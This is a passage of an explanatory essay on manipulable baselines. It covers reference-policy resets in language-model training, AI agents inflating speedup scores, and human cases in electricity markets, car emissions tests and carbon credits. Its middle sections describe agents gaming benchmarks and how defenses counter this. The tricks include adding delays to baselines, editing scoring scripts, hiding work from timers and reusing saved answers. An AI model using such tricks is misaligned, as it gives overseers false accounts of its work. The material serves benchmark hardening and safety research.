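| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

With a fixed reference, the model gives the answer at most 2.7% of the time, however long training lasts, but with repeated resets the probability approaches 100% for any β. A limit on each round therefore doesn't limit the total change, a weakness shared by the stepwise inaction baseline. The five rounds' divergences, each measured from the reference current at the time, add up to only 0.31, although the final model's divergence from the starting model is 2.09.

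R is the reward model's score, which may differ from the answer's real quality. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1 point, resets multiply that answer's odds by as much as if it were really 1 point better.

### Results with and without resets

In Ackermann and colleagues' main experiment, resets mostly made the model better, although the formula suggests that they should eventually make a model exploit its reward model. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. Skywork, a large existing reward model, stood in for human judgment. It labeled the pairs of summaries used to train a smaller reward model, and it later compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset. Training used GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. In the runs with resets, the current model became the new reference every 200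 steps.

They also trained models to follow general instructions from a dataset called AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the source of preferences and the final judge. The percentages show how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's:

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
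| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Three of the four summarization models improved substantially with resets, and the smallest Pythia model with resets beat one almost three times its size without them. On AlpacaFarm, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and made the largest one worse. The smallest and largest models trained there for at most 500 steps, which allowed only two resets at 200 steps a round. This may partly explain the weaker results.

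Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm process, including reward model training, twice more for the 1.5B model. In one repeat, resets scored 22.3% and a fixed reference scored 25.1%. In the other, which had the most accurate reward model, resets scored 42.4% and a fixed reference scored 38.5%. This fits the formula, since resets amplify whatever the reward model scores highly. The variation between runs of the same method is also a reason for caution about the summarization figures.

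### Why a weaker penalty did not match resets

According to Ackermann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) originally introduced resets in training for reasoning because the KL penalty eventually outweighed the reward. If resets only prevented that, a smaller β should work just as well.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this with Pythia 1B. By the formula, five rounds at a β of 0.3 have the same optimum as a single round at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two versions scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the version with resets scored much higher on Skywork, the stand-in for human judgment. No fixed β they tried did as well. They also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by two in the second round, by three in the third, and so on. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

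They explain this by where each round of training ends up. After a reset, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued beyond that point, the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change, became smaller. The largest loss of reward from 32 random changes to the parameters also fell, as did the reward model's error in predicting which of the current model's own summaries Skywork would prefer.

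They argue that errors in a reward model often form narrow peaks. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but not if the formatting changed slightly. Real quality should change more gradually. On this account, a long round of training tends to settle in a flatter region, where the scores are more trustworthy, and the reset then keeps the model near that region. Reducing β while keeping the original reference has no such effect. Longer rounds did give better results, but 400 steps per round required too much compute to be practical.

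If this is right, the new reference is a better anchor than the original. The evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive, because the measurements fell together and nobody varied them separately. The supporting proof also assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues found more support when they removed the reference altogether and penalized steep gradients directly, and the 3B model's win rate on AlpacaFarm rose to 59.2%. This is good evidence that flat regions are valuable, but resets on the same task did worse than a fixed reference. They also warn that a flat region can be wrong, and that favoring it could then encourage the model to exploit the reward.

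### The earlier version: trust-region DPO

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tried updating the reference in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers, rather than a separate reward model, to train a language model to prefer the chosen answers more strongly than the reference does. Their "trust-region" versions either copied the current model into the reference at regular intervals or blended in a fraction of it at every step.

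They acknowledge that this relaxes the original limit on divergence, but argue that moving away from the starting model is fine if the results improve. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, copying every 32 steps raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 18.2% to 27.7%. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia 6.9B model with copying every 512 steps won 49.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 41.0%. Blending at that size won only 40.0% and lost 47.8%, so the benefit depended on how they moved the reference.

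They also compared models that had moved equally far from the original model. At small distances, fixed and updated references gave similar results. At larger distances, GPT-4 rated the models with updated references higher on qualities such as coherence and harmlessness. Lowering β with a fixed reference let a model move just as far, but with worse results. The ratings come from one automated judge and 150 provocative prompts, but like the later GRPO experiments, they suggest that distance from the original model is a poor measure of harm by itself.

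The two groups explain the benefit differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that DPO often makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, so answers outside the training data gain probability. They argue that updating the reference helps training escape this. Ackermann and colleagues reply that this can't explain their own results, because GRPO doesn't have the problem. When they tested trust-region DPO on summaries, it changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. They suspect that DPO gains little because it has no reward model with peaks to avoid, but that leaves the gains in the 2024 study unexplained.

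### Reference drift

Verma (2026) is more skeptical of moving the reference. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's guide based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a failure called reference drift. The reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but the divergence from the reference grows without limit, and scores on a separate test fall between about steps 100 and 300. Verma blames a penalty that is too weak and recommends a β of at least 0.001.

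Verma also warns that updating the reference changes what the penalty means. If the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the original model's abilities, each update weakens that constraint. Unless the training method was designed for a moving reference, Verma advises keeping the original, raising β or stopping earlier. Yet the same chapter's summary lists updating the reference about every 100 steps as a fix. By the formula, that would counteract raising β, since three rounds at β = 0.001 have the same optimum as one round at about 0.00033.

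This advice conflicts less with the summarization results than it seems to. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried β values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so the penalty within each round was much stronger. At a β of 0.3, the optimum would take ten rounds, or 2,000 steps, to match that of the weakest fixed penalty they tried. A developer who added resets but kept the old β would loosen the constraint much sooner. Verma's 0.001 isn't directly comparable with these values because the right β depends on the scale of the reward.

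Resets can also hide drift. Verma suggests treating a KL divergence above about 0.5 as a sign that the model has drifted too far. In the five-round example, the divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.12, although the divergence from the original model passes 0.5 in the fourth round. Developers who reset the reference can still detect this drift by keeping a copy of the original model for monitoring, even if the penalty no longer uses it.

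Tests outside language models also give little support for moving the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied ways to repair a faulty reward function using simulated judgments about which of two courses of action was better. Their four simulated tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a gridworld. Two of the rival methods they tested penalized an agent for departing from a reference policy and learned from the judgments over repeated rounds. To see whether the fixed reference was holding these methods back, they also ran versions that replaced it with the latest policy after each round. These versions did not perform substantially better.

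That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the moving reference. The reward function also changed after every round, and the simulated judges compared the agent's behavior with the reference policy's, so replacing the reference changed the data too. The penalty applied to the situations the agent reached rather than to the probabilities of words. Still, the result suggests that updating the reference doesn't always bring the benefit seen in summarization.

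### Does the model move the reference on purpose?

The formula implies that, for a given β, every reset of the reference weakens the constraint. Whether the trained model moves the reference on purpose is a separate question, which depends on what training rewards the model for.

The model's behavior shapes each new reference, but in most of these experiments the model couldn't affect when the reference was updated, because the researchers set a schedule. The exception is Liu and colleagues' method, which resets the reference when the reward stalls, so a model could in principle cause an earlier reset if it stopped improving.

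Nothing in the training encourages this. In Ackermann and colleagues' setup, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the reference stays the same while the training program scores that answer. An answer that sacrificed reward to hasten a reset would score below average, so training would make it less likely. DPO works on fixed examples, and Gorbatovski and colleagues specify that training treats the reference as a constant, so training doesn't adjust the model for its effect on later references. Under the causal path test, no path runs from an answer through a later reference to that answer's reward.

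This is an argument about incentives, and none of these studies tested whether a model would steer its own resets. A model that understood its training and cared about later rounds might have a reason to steer them, even though training hadn't rewarded it for doing so. Experiments with small models that write single answers provide little evidence about that possibility. A direct test would reset one group of models whenever reward stalled, and a comparison group the same number of times on a schedule. Earlier or more frequent stalls in the first group would be a sign of steering.

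The researchers, by contrast, move the reference on purpose. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried a range of intervals and blending fractions, and Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β for each method. Development teams keep the settings that score best. If the score comes from an imperfect judge, this search can favor an update schedule that lets the model exploit the judge, even if the model has no incentive to influence the schedule. The risk is greater when the same judge supplies both the training preferences and the final grades, as GPT-4.1 Nano did on AlpacaFarm.

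## Tests of AI agents scored by speedup over a baseline

Ordinary training gives a language model no reason to steer its reference policy. An AI agent that has to make a program faster is in a different position, because its score may depend on a baseline it can reach. The usual score is

speedup = baseline time / new time

where the baseline time is how long the original program takes and the new time is how long the agent's version takes. Suppose the original takes 10 milliseconds and the agent's version takes 9, for a speedup of about 1.1. If the agent adds a 50-millisecond delay to the original, the baseline time becomes 60 milliseconds and the speedup becomes 6.7, although the new program is no faster than before. To earn 6.7 honestly, the agent would have to cut the new time to 1.5 milliseconds.

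Doubling the baseline time raises the score exactly as much as halving the new time. The hardware limits how much an agent can gain by making the new program faster, but slowing the baseline can raise the score without limit.

A benchmark could time the original code in advance and store the result where the agent can't reach it. However, processors slow down when they get hot, so a stored time may not be a fair comparison. For this reason, *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a test of agents that restructure large programs, alternates between running the original code and the new code. The original code then has to be present while the benchmark measures the agent's work, which may let the agent interfere with it.

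### The 50-millisecond delay

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. The agent read the script that measured performance, added 50 milliseconds to the baseline, cut the number of timed repetitions from ten to two, and made only a superficial change to the program. The reported speedup was 5.1, of which the paper attributes 4.7 to the changes to the measurement. In its reasoning, the agent called changing the repetitions "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

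The example is one of six "synthetic reconstructions" of patterns that recurred across runs, rather than a record of a single run, and the paper doesn't name the model. Baseline edits aren't counted separately but fall under tampering, which covers any change to the code or settings that determine the score. Tampering of every kind made up 19% of exploits. Agents used an exploit in an average of 6.5% of runs, so tampering occurred in about 1% of runs, and baseline edits were at most that common. Tampering was a leading type of exploit for four models: OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

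The study tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four families of tasks: processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked steps. The instructions didn't mention monitoring or cheating. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

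These rates include every kind of exploit, such as copying answers from files that weren't part of the task, so they are weak evidence about baselines in particular. The models tested are also now old. OpenAI, for example, has since released its GPT-6 models.

The results suggest that training affects how often a model uses exploits. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. On the program-speedup tasks, V3 used exploits 0.7% of the time and R1-Zero 15.8%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

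### Locking the scoring code

One defense against an agent that edits the scoring script is to restrict its access to files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, removing unnecessary files from the agent's workspace reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. Protecting the scoring files and grading more strictly reduced it to 3.8%. The full set of defenses, which also randomized intermediate outputs and verified each step, reduced it to 0.8%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%).

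In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested a locked evaluator on its own. Their agents edited files to improve a machine-learning model that judged credit risk, classified images or detected sentiment in text. In one condition, the agents could edit everything, including the script that calculated the score. In another, the researchers calculated the score with an untouched copy of the script outside the workspace.

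Agents that were not told to cheat tried to tamper with the script in half of the ordinary runs. Locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero but increased the median running time by about 25–31%. The extra time seems to come mostly from repeated checks on agents that keep making changes. The strictest restrictions added only about 2% to the running time of a control agent that made no edits.

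The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. Any edit that changed how the script calculated or reported the score counted as an attempt, even if it was a mistake. The rate was exactly half for both models, and the study pooled equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

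The result for locking is more convincing, because an agent can't change a score by editing a file that the scorer doesn't use. But these scores measured accuracy rather than speedup, so the study didn't test whether an agent could slow down a program that the locked script had to run. Even with the evaluator locked, a scripted attacker still succeeded in every run by reading the held-out test data, until the researchers blocked that too.

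### Slowing the original without editing it

An agent can sometimes slow the baseline program without touching the scoring script. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) observed this on KernelBench, where models write kernels (small programs for graphics processors). Each kernel is scored by its speedup over a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

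The researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to get a high score without doing the task, and let it read the scoring code but not change it. On one problem, the model found that it could raise the speedup by making either its own program faster or the reference program slower. Its submission located the reference program in memory and made it do useless work during the timed runs, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862.

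This is good evidence that a model can discover the exploit, but not that one would use it without being told to cheat. Even agents told to cheat rarely used it. Those that could read the scoring code used it twice, and it never appeared in 49 attempts at the same problem without access to the code. A true rate as high as 6% could still plausibly produce no cases in that many attempts.

Zhong and colleagues also describe a possible case in published results. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a system called CUDA Agent to write kernels and released an archive of its output. In at least nine out of ten sampled results on simple problems, the new program switched a shared setting to faster, less precise arithmetic while it ran, then switched it back, which would leave the reference program running at the slower setting. This moves the baseline only if the reference would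 otherwise have used the faster setting. If not, the new program only gained an unfair advantage from its lower precision.

Neither method changes the reference program's file. *FrontierRefactor* checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the baseline code before every trial, which would detect an edited file but not interference in memory. To prevent such interference, a benchmark has to keep the two programs apart while they run.

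In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) protect the reference program's settings through the harness, the software that runs an agent and scores its attempts. The harness restores the required precision settings before timing the reference program and rejects any submission that changes prohibited settings, the reference program or the timer. Under these rules, GPT-6 Sol achieved the best average speedup in their main comparison, 2.34, with 50 attempts at each of 50 KernelBench problems.

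Zhong and colleagues automated the search for defenses. One model attacked the scoring code and another patched it. Each patch stayed only if a known correct solution still passed. Among other changes, the final scoring code ran the reference and the new program in separate processes. Without hints, 76% of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded before the patches and none succeeded afterward.

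For that result, an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12, so an agent that raised its reported speedup from 1.1 to 6.7 by adding a delay would not have counted. The patched code also rejected every honest solution in the test, because the one correct solution used to check the patches worked differently from most others. After another round of repairs loosened two of the defenses, the code accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% by Claude Opus 4.7.

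### Limits computed from the hardware

A different approach is to compare the new program with the fastest time the hardware allows. An agent can't change this limit by slowing another program. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 processor:

1. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. At a peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second, that requires at least 0.138 milliseconds.
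2. The processor must also move about 96 megabytes of data. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that requires at least 0.029 milliseconds.
3. The two can overlap, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If a program appears to finish sooner, something is wrong with the measurement or the program.

If the limit is used only as a check, it can reveal an impossibly fast new program but not a slowed baseline. In the opening example, the agent adds the delay to the original program, and the new program still takes a plausible 9 milliseconds.

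Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, build the limit into the score. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the fastest time the hardware allows. Their benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. If B is the baseline time, K the new program's time and L the limit, the score is

(B − L) / [(K − L) + (B − L)]

A program that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 1 millisecond, the opening example would give:

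| Case | Speedup | SOL score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 10 ms, new program 9 ms | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Baseline slowed to 60 ms, new program 9 ms | 6.7 | 0.88 |
| Baseline 10 ms, new program really cut to 1.5 ms | 6.7 | 0.95 |

The formula still contains a baseline time, so slowing the baseline would raise the score, up to the limit of 1. The baseline is protected because it is an unreleased program, separate from the reference that agents receive, and because the benchmark calculates scores from it after timing the submissions.

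Lin and colleagues plan to replace the baselines as better programs appear. If the 9-millisecond program became the new baseline, its score would fall from 0.53 to 0.5. This creates a mild ratchet effect, because developers who expect to enter again have some reason to hold back a faster program, although doing so also means a lower score now.

The hardware limit can be wrong as well. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the data and the operations in the reference program, so it can be too high when the data's structure allows a shortcut. Tam and colleagues excluded eight KernelBench problems because simple algebra removed most of the work. SOL-ExecBench therefore reasonably treats a time below the limit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating. The method also requires calculating the minimum work a task needs, which is feasible for multiplying matrices but much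 harder for a large program with many functions.

### Exploits that leave the baseline alone

Even a baseline that no agent can move doesn't make a speedup trustworthy. Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on SOL-ExecBench and flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploits. The most common types were:

| Exploit | Share of all submissions | What it falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 6.4% | Result |
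| Replacing the functions that measure time | 3.3% | New program's time |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't record it | 2.5% | New program's time |
| Saving an earlier answer and returning it again | 1.6% | New program's time |

None of these involves slowing the baseline. But the agents had no access to the scoring baseline, so the figures can't show how often they would have slowed it if they could.

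KernelBench provides better evidence on that point because agents could interfere with its reference program. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports about the benchmark, and only the one that uses the shared precision setting slows the baseline. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs written by a model in training hid some of their work from KernelBench's timer, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times from programs that returned saved answers. Agents may favor such exploits because they are already writing the new program, whereas slowing the baseline requires them to find and change something else.

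*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) shows the same problem with newer models and a fixed baseline. Agents had two hours to set up a server that ran a language model as fast as possible, and were scored by its speedup over the PyTorch baseline. A second AI agent inspected each run for cheating and flagged 11 of 180 (6.1%). In one flagged run, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that appeared to produce each token, or word fragment, in 6.4 nanoseconds. The server passed the separate accuracy test by less than one question.

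Checking the reported speed against a hardware limit would have exposed that server immediately. The language model had about 7 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, reading them once from memory at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 2 milliseconds, roughly 300,000 times the reported time per token. Known techniques can produce several tokens per reading, but nowhere near 300,000.

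Smaller deceptions are harder to catch this way. If a kernel takes 9 milliseconds but the timer misses half of its work, it appears to take 4.5 milliseconds, which is still above a limit of 1 millisecond. SOL-ExecBench therefore uses a language model to inspect the code before a program runs, and checks for hidden work during the run. *CANN Bench* (2026), which also scores programs against hardware limits, requires evidence that the submitted program did its work on the intended chip and checks its output case by case.

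## Records from regulated industries

Plants in real electricity markets have acted much like the invented plant that runs idle machines to inflate its baseline. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) polices wholesale electricity. Its investigators can demand emails, meter readings and sworn testimony, so their files show what managers planned as well as what their plants did.

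### Two paper mills in Maine

From 2005 to 2012, the grid operator ISO New England ran a program that paid large customers to take less power from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. A new customer's baseline was its average grid use in those hours on its first five business days. After that, the operator updated the baseline daily from the latest meter readings, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut its use. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

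FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how the Rumford paper mill used this rule. The mill needed about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it on site. In late July 2007, while the grid operator was measuring the baseline, Rumford's managers told their staff to turn the generator down during program hours. The mill used no more electricity than usual, but its purchases from the grid rose from 5–10 megawatts to 30–45.

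Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on the extra power and recover it within a week. From July 31, the mill ran as it always had and offered almost every working day to cut its power use at the program's minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted nearly every offer, and the baseline hardly changed for six months.

The baseline applied on about 130 paid days, so each extra megawatt-hour used on a measuring day earned payment for about 26 megawatt-hours, by Ellman and Xiao's formula. Consumers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened, about 28 times what the extra power cost. Rumford received $2.84 million of this. The rest went to its consultant and to Constellation, the energy company that enrolled it in the program.

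A second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same on a smaller scale. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the mill turned a generator down by 3 megawatts on the days when its baseline was measured, which raised its grid use from about 16 megawatts to 19.

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra power on the measuring days | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Program's payment for the first day | $36,193 | $5,015 |
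| Total payments | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
| Mill's share | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |

At the first day's rate, each mill's share covered its costs within four days.

Lincoln's baseline was less stable than Rumford's. On seven days the operator accepted no offer from Lincoln, mostly because the mill had missed the deadline, and the ordinary updating rule applied again. By February 2008, the baseline had fallen by 1.66 megawatts, more than half of the original inflation, which shows that the scheme depended on keeping the baseline frozen.

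In February 2008, the operator addressed the freeze by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, so that it would reject offers more often and baselines would adjust. It had considered changing the baseline formula, but thought that could take from several months to more than a year. After the change, a new customer could still inflate its first baseline, but would find the inflated baseline harder to preserve.

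### The defenses and the outcomes

Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. It agreed to repay the $2.84 million it had received and to pay a $10 million penalty. Because the company was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both, only $200,000 more than the repayment alone. Ignoring legal costs, a company that knew it would pay that amount if caught would have found the plan worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught was above 89%. With the full penalty, the threshold would have been 21%.

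Lincoln contested the charge, arguing that nobody had told customers with their own generators how to set a baseline. It also argued that its generator was already reducing its demand on the grid, so the right baseline was the mill's whole consumption with the generator off. The second argument raises a real question about the baseline, because grid operators have disagreed about whether on-site generation counts as a reduction. FERC has approved rules in New York that deny payment for it and rules in New England that allow it.

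FERC replied that the program only required customers to run their plants as usual, which includes running a generator they would run anyway. The timing supports FERC. Lincoln turned its generator down shortly before 7 a.m. and back up just after 6 p.m., so it was below its normal level only while the operator was measuring.

FERC ordered Lincoln to repay its $379,016 and pay a $5 million penalty, but the mill went bankrupt before a court ruled on the order. In the settlement approved in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted both amounts as claims in its bankruptcy, again without admitting or denying fraud. How much it would pay depended on the bankruptcy court.

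The longest dispute involved Richard Silkman, who devised Rumford's plan, and his consulting firm, Competitive Energy Services. According to a separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the firm argued that Rumford's dealings with the grid varied so much from day to day that nobody could define a normal baseline. It blamed the program's fixed minimum price for the frozen baseline, and pointed out that nuclear plants also receive payments for running when they would have run anyway. It also said that Silkman had explained the plan to Constellation, though FERC's staff found no credible evidence of this.

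Rumford spent $120,000 on power it could have generated more cheaply, and FERC concluded that the only purpose was to raise the baseline. Rumford's usual consumption may well have been hard to determine to the nearest megawatt, but that doesn't explain the purchase.

FERC fined the firm $7.5 million and Silkman $1.25 million. A spokesman told the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, that they had not had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses. They took the case to federal court, where their early objections failed. A judge in Massachusetts found that they had received fair notice that such conduct was illegal, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2016), a law firm's newsletter. A judge in Maine later ruled that FERC had not run out of time (Troutman Energy Report, 2019).

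The two sides settled in November 2020, more than thirteen years after the measuring days. FERC's list of penalties gives the terms as $708,159 from the firm, $600,000 from Silkman, and repayment of the $166,841 that the firm had earned from the program. The settlement ended the case before a trial on whether the plan was fraud.

### A factory that vented its product

A later case matches the invented plant even more closely. Linde, an industrial gas company, runs a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and can draw 330 megawatts. Linde joined a demand-response program run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. MISO set baselines from ordinary days in the previous 45, and normally left out days on which it had accepted an offer.

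FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) reports that Linde calculated that the best schedule under this rule was seven days of heavy electricity use, which would set the baseline for the next 38 paid days. Between December 2019 and February 2022, its heavy periods averaged 6.5 days and its paid periods averaged 41. From 2020, Linde also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity and released the resulting gases into the air.

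The 45-day window prevented Linde from keeping one inflated baseline indefinitely, as Rumford almost had. But Linde could still inflate the baseline again each time it expired, because it needed to do so on only about 14% of days. Between 2017 and 2022, Linde made about $48.5 million and the utility that sponsored it received $7.7 million. Both repaid the money, and Linde paid a penalty of $10.5 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation.

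Linde planned its electricity use before it offered any cuts, and it kept to the plan when MISO accepted its offers. The offers therefore didn't change how much electricity it used, so FERC could make its case without estimating Linde's true baseline. This test is useful to investigators, but it requires access to a company's internal plans.

In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million plus interest. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that didn't reduce energy use. FERC accused the companies of claiming credit for savings they hadn't caused, but its summary doesn't describe them moving a baseline.

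### European carmakers between two tests

Under European Union law, new cars had to emit no more than 95 grams of CO2 per kilometer on average by 2021, measured with the older NEDC laboratory test. In 2017, the European Commission proposed further cuts of 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030. Those cuts would start from carmakers' 2021 emissions on a newer test, WLTP. A high result on the new test would therefore make the later targets easier to meet, but it wouldn't affect whether a carmaker met the 2021 limit, which still relied on the old test.

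In July 2018, the campaign group Transport & Environment published a letter and an accompanying paper from the EU's industry and climate commissioners. As Transport & Environment's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests* describes, the commissioners warned that carmakers were inflating results on the new test. A companion article, Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*, lists the methods:

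- Carmakers switched off the start-stop function, which normally saves fuel by stopping the engine when the car is standing still.
- They tested cars with depleted batteries, which made the engines burn more fuel.
- They adjusted the pattern of gear changes.
- They declared official values higher than the ones they had measured.

The figures came from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. In 114 sets of test data, it found that declared values were on average 4.5% above measured values, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, an article from the BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing association. On the old test, declared values were typically about 4% below measured values. Carmakers thus declared low values on the test that had a limit to meet and high values on the test that would set a baseline.

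The contrast fits the incentives but doesn't prove intent, because a carmaker might also declare a high value on an unfamiliar test to leave a margin for error. Setting up test cars differently for the old and new tests is harder to explain innocently, but the Joint Research Centre reported only "some evidence" of it.

Transport & Environment used the Commission's findings to work out an example. A car that should emit 100 grams per kilometer on the new test measures 105 because of how the carmaker sets it up. The carmaker then declares a value 4.5% higher, or about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 grams, while the same cut from 100 would give 85, so the car's emissions have to fall by only 6.5% from the original 100 grams.

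In general, if a carmaker inflates the starting value by a fraction i and the rule requires a cut of c, the real cut is

1 − (1 + i)(1 − c)

With the starting value inflated by 10%, this gives:

| Required cut | Real cut | Share of the required cut lost |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

An inflated baseline matters most when the required cut is small. The EU later raised its 2030 target for cars to a 55% cut, which would have made an inflated baseline less useful to carmakers even if nobody had corrected it.

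Carmakers denied manipulating the results. They also had a reason not to inflate them, since many countries tax cars according to their emissions, and a high value could make a car more expensive than its rivals. Transport & Environment (2018) argues that this disadvantage is instead evidence of collusion, because carmakers would have accepted it only if they had agreed to inflate their values together.

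Collusion would make sense here, as it did in the envelope experiment, because the starting value was an industry-wide average. One carmaker acting alone would bear the whole cost of higher taxes on its cars but get only a small part of the benefit. But the declared values would look the same if every carmaker had separately left a safety margin, so the test data alone can't establish that they colluded.

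In December 2018, the European Commission changed the reporting rules for vans through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018), which requires manufacturers to report the data needed to establish the gap between declared and measured emissions values in 2020. A parallel regulation covers cars. The 2019 law that set the targets then based the starting value on measured emissions.

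With this repair, manufacturers no longer gain by declaring a high value, but they still gain by making a car perform badly in the test. In the example, the starting value falls from 110 to 105, so the 2025 target becomes about 89 grams, which recovers roughly half of the lost stringency.

The official target for 2025 was 93.6 grams, which implies a starting value of about 110. The resemblance to the campaigners' figure is a coincidence. Their example starts with a car that emits 100 grams on the new test. The official starting value comes from converting the old limit of 95 grams to the new test, which generally gives higher readings for the same car. The official figure therefore doesn't show whether any inflation remained.

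### Waste gas that earned credits

Carbon markets created a different baseline problem. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory could earn credits through a project that destroyed greenhouse gases, then sell the credits to buyers who had emission limits to meet. The baseline was the amount of gas that would have escaped without the project. If a factory would otherwise have released all its waste gas, its baseline was the amount it generated, which its managers could influence.

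Factories earned especially many credits for destroying two of these gases. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and the treaty's accounting rules treated one metric ton of it as equal to 11,700 tons of CO2. A ton of sulfur hexafluoride, or SF6, which insulates electrical equipment, counted as 23,900 tons. A factory could earn far more from the credits than it spent destroying the gas.

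Suppose a factory generates 150 tons of HFC-23 a year, burns all of it, and earns about 1.76 million credits, each worth one ton of CO2. If the managers run the process less efficiently, so that it generates 300 tons, and burn all of that too, they earn about 3.51 million. The factory releases almost no HFC-23 in either case, but buyers of the credits can now emit an extra 1.76 million tons of CO2 in exchange for the destruction of gas the factory didn't need to generate.

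*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) reports that every one of these projects increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn extra carbon credits.

Increased production of the main product or aging equipment could explain a rise in waste gas at one factory, but neither explains well why all the projects reached record levels after the same kind of change in what they could earn. Still, the study covers only a handful of projects and has no comparison group of similar Russian factories without credits, so the argument depends mostly on timing.

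Regulators already knew of a remedy. In the Kyoto Protocol's parallel scheme for developing countries, the HFC-23 rules limited how much HCFC-22 production could count and how much waste gas could count per ton of product. In the example, a factory with a cap of 150 tons could still generate 300, but it would earn nothing for the second 150. Russia approved its own projects without international review, and Schneider and Kollmuss conclude that adequate oversight is crucial.

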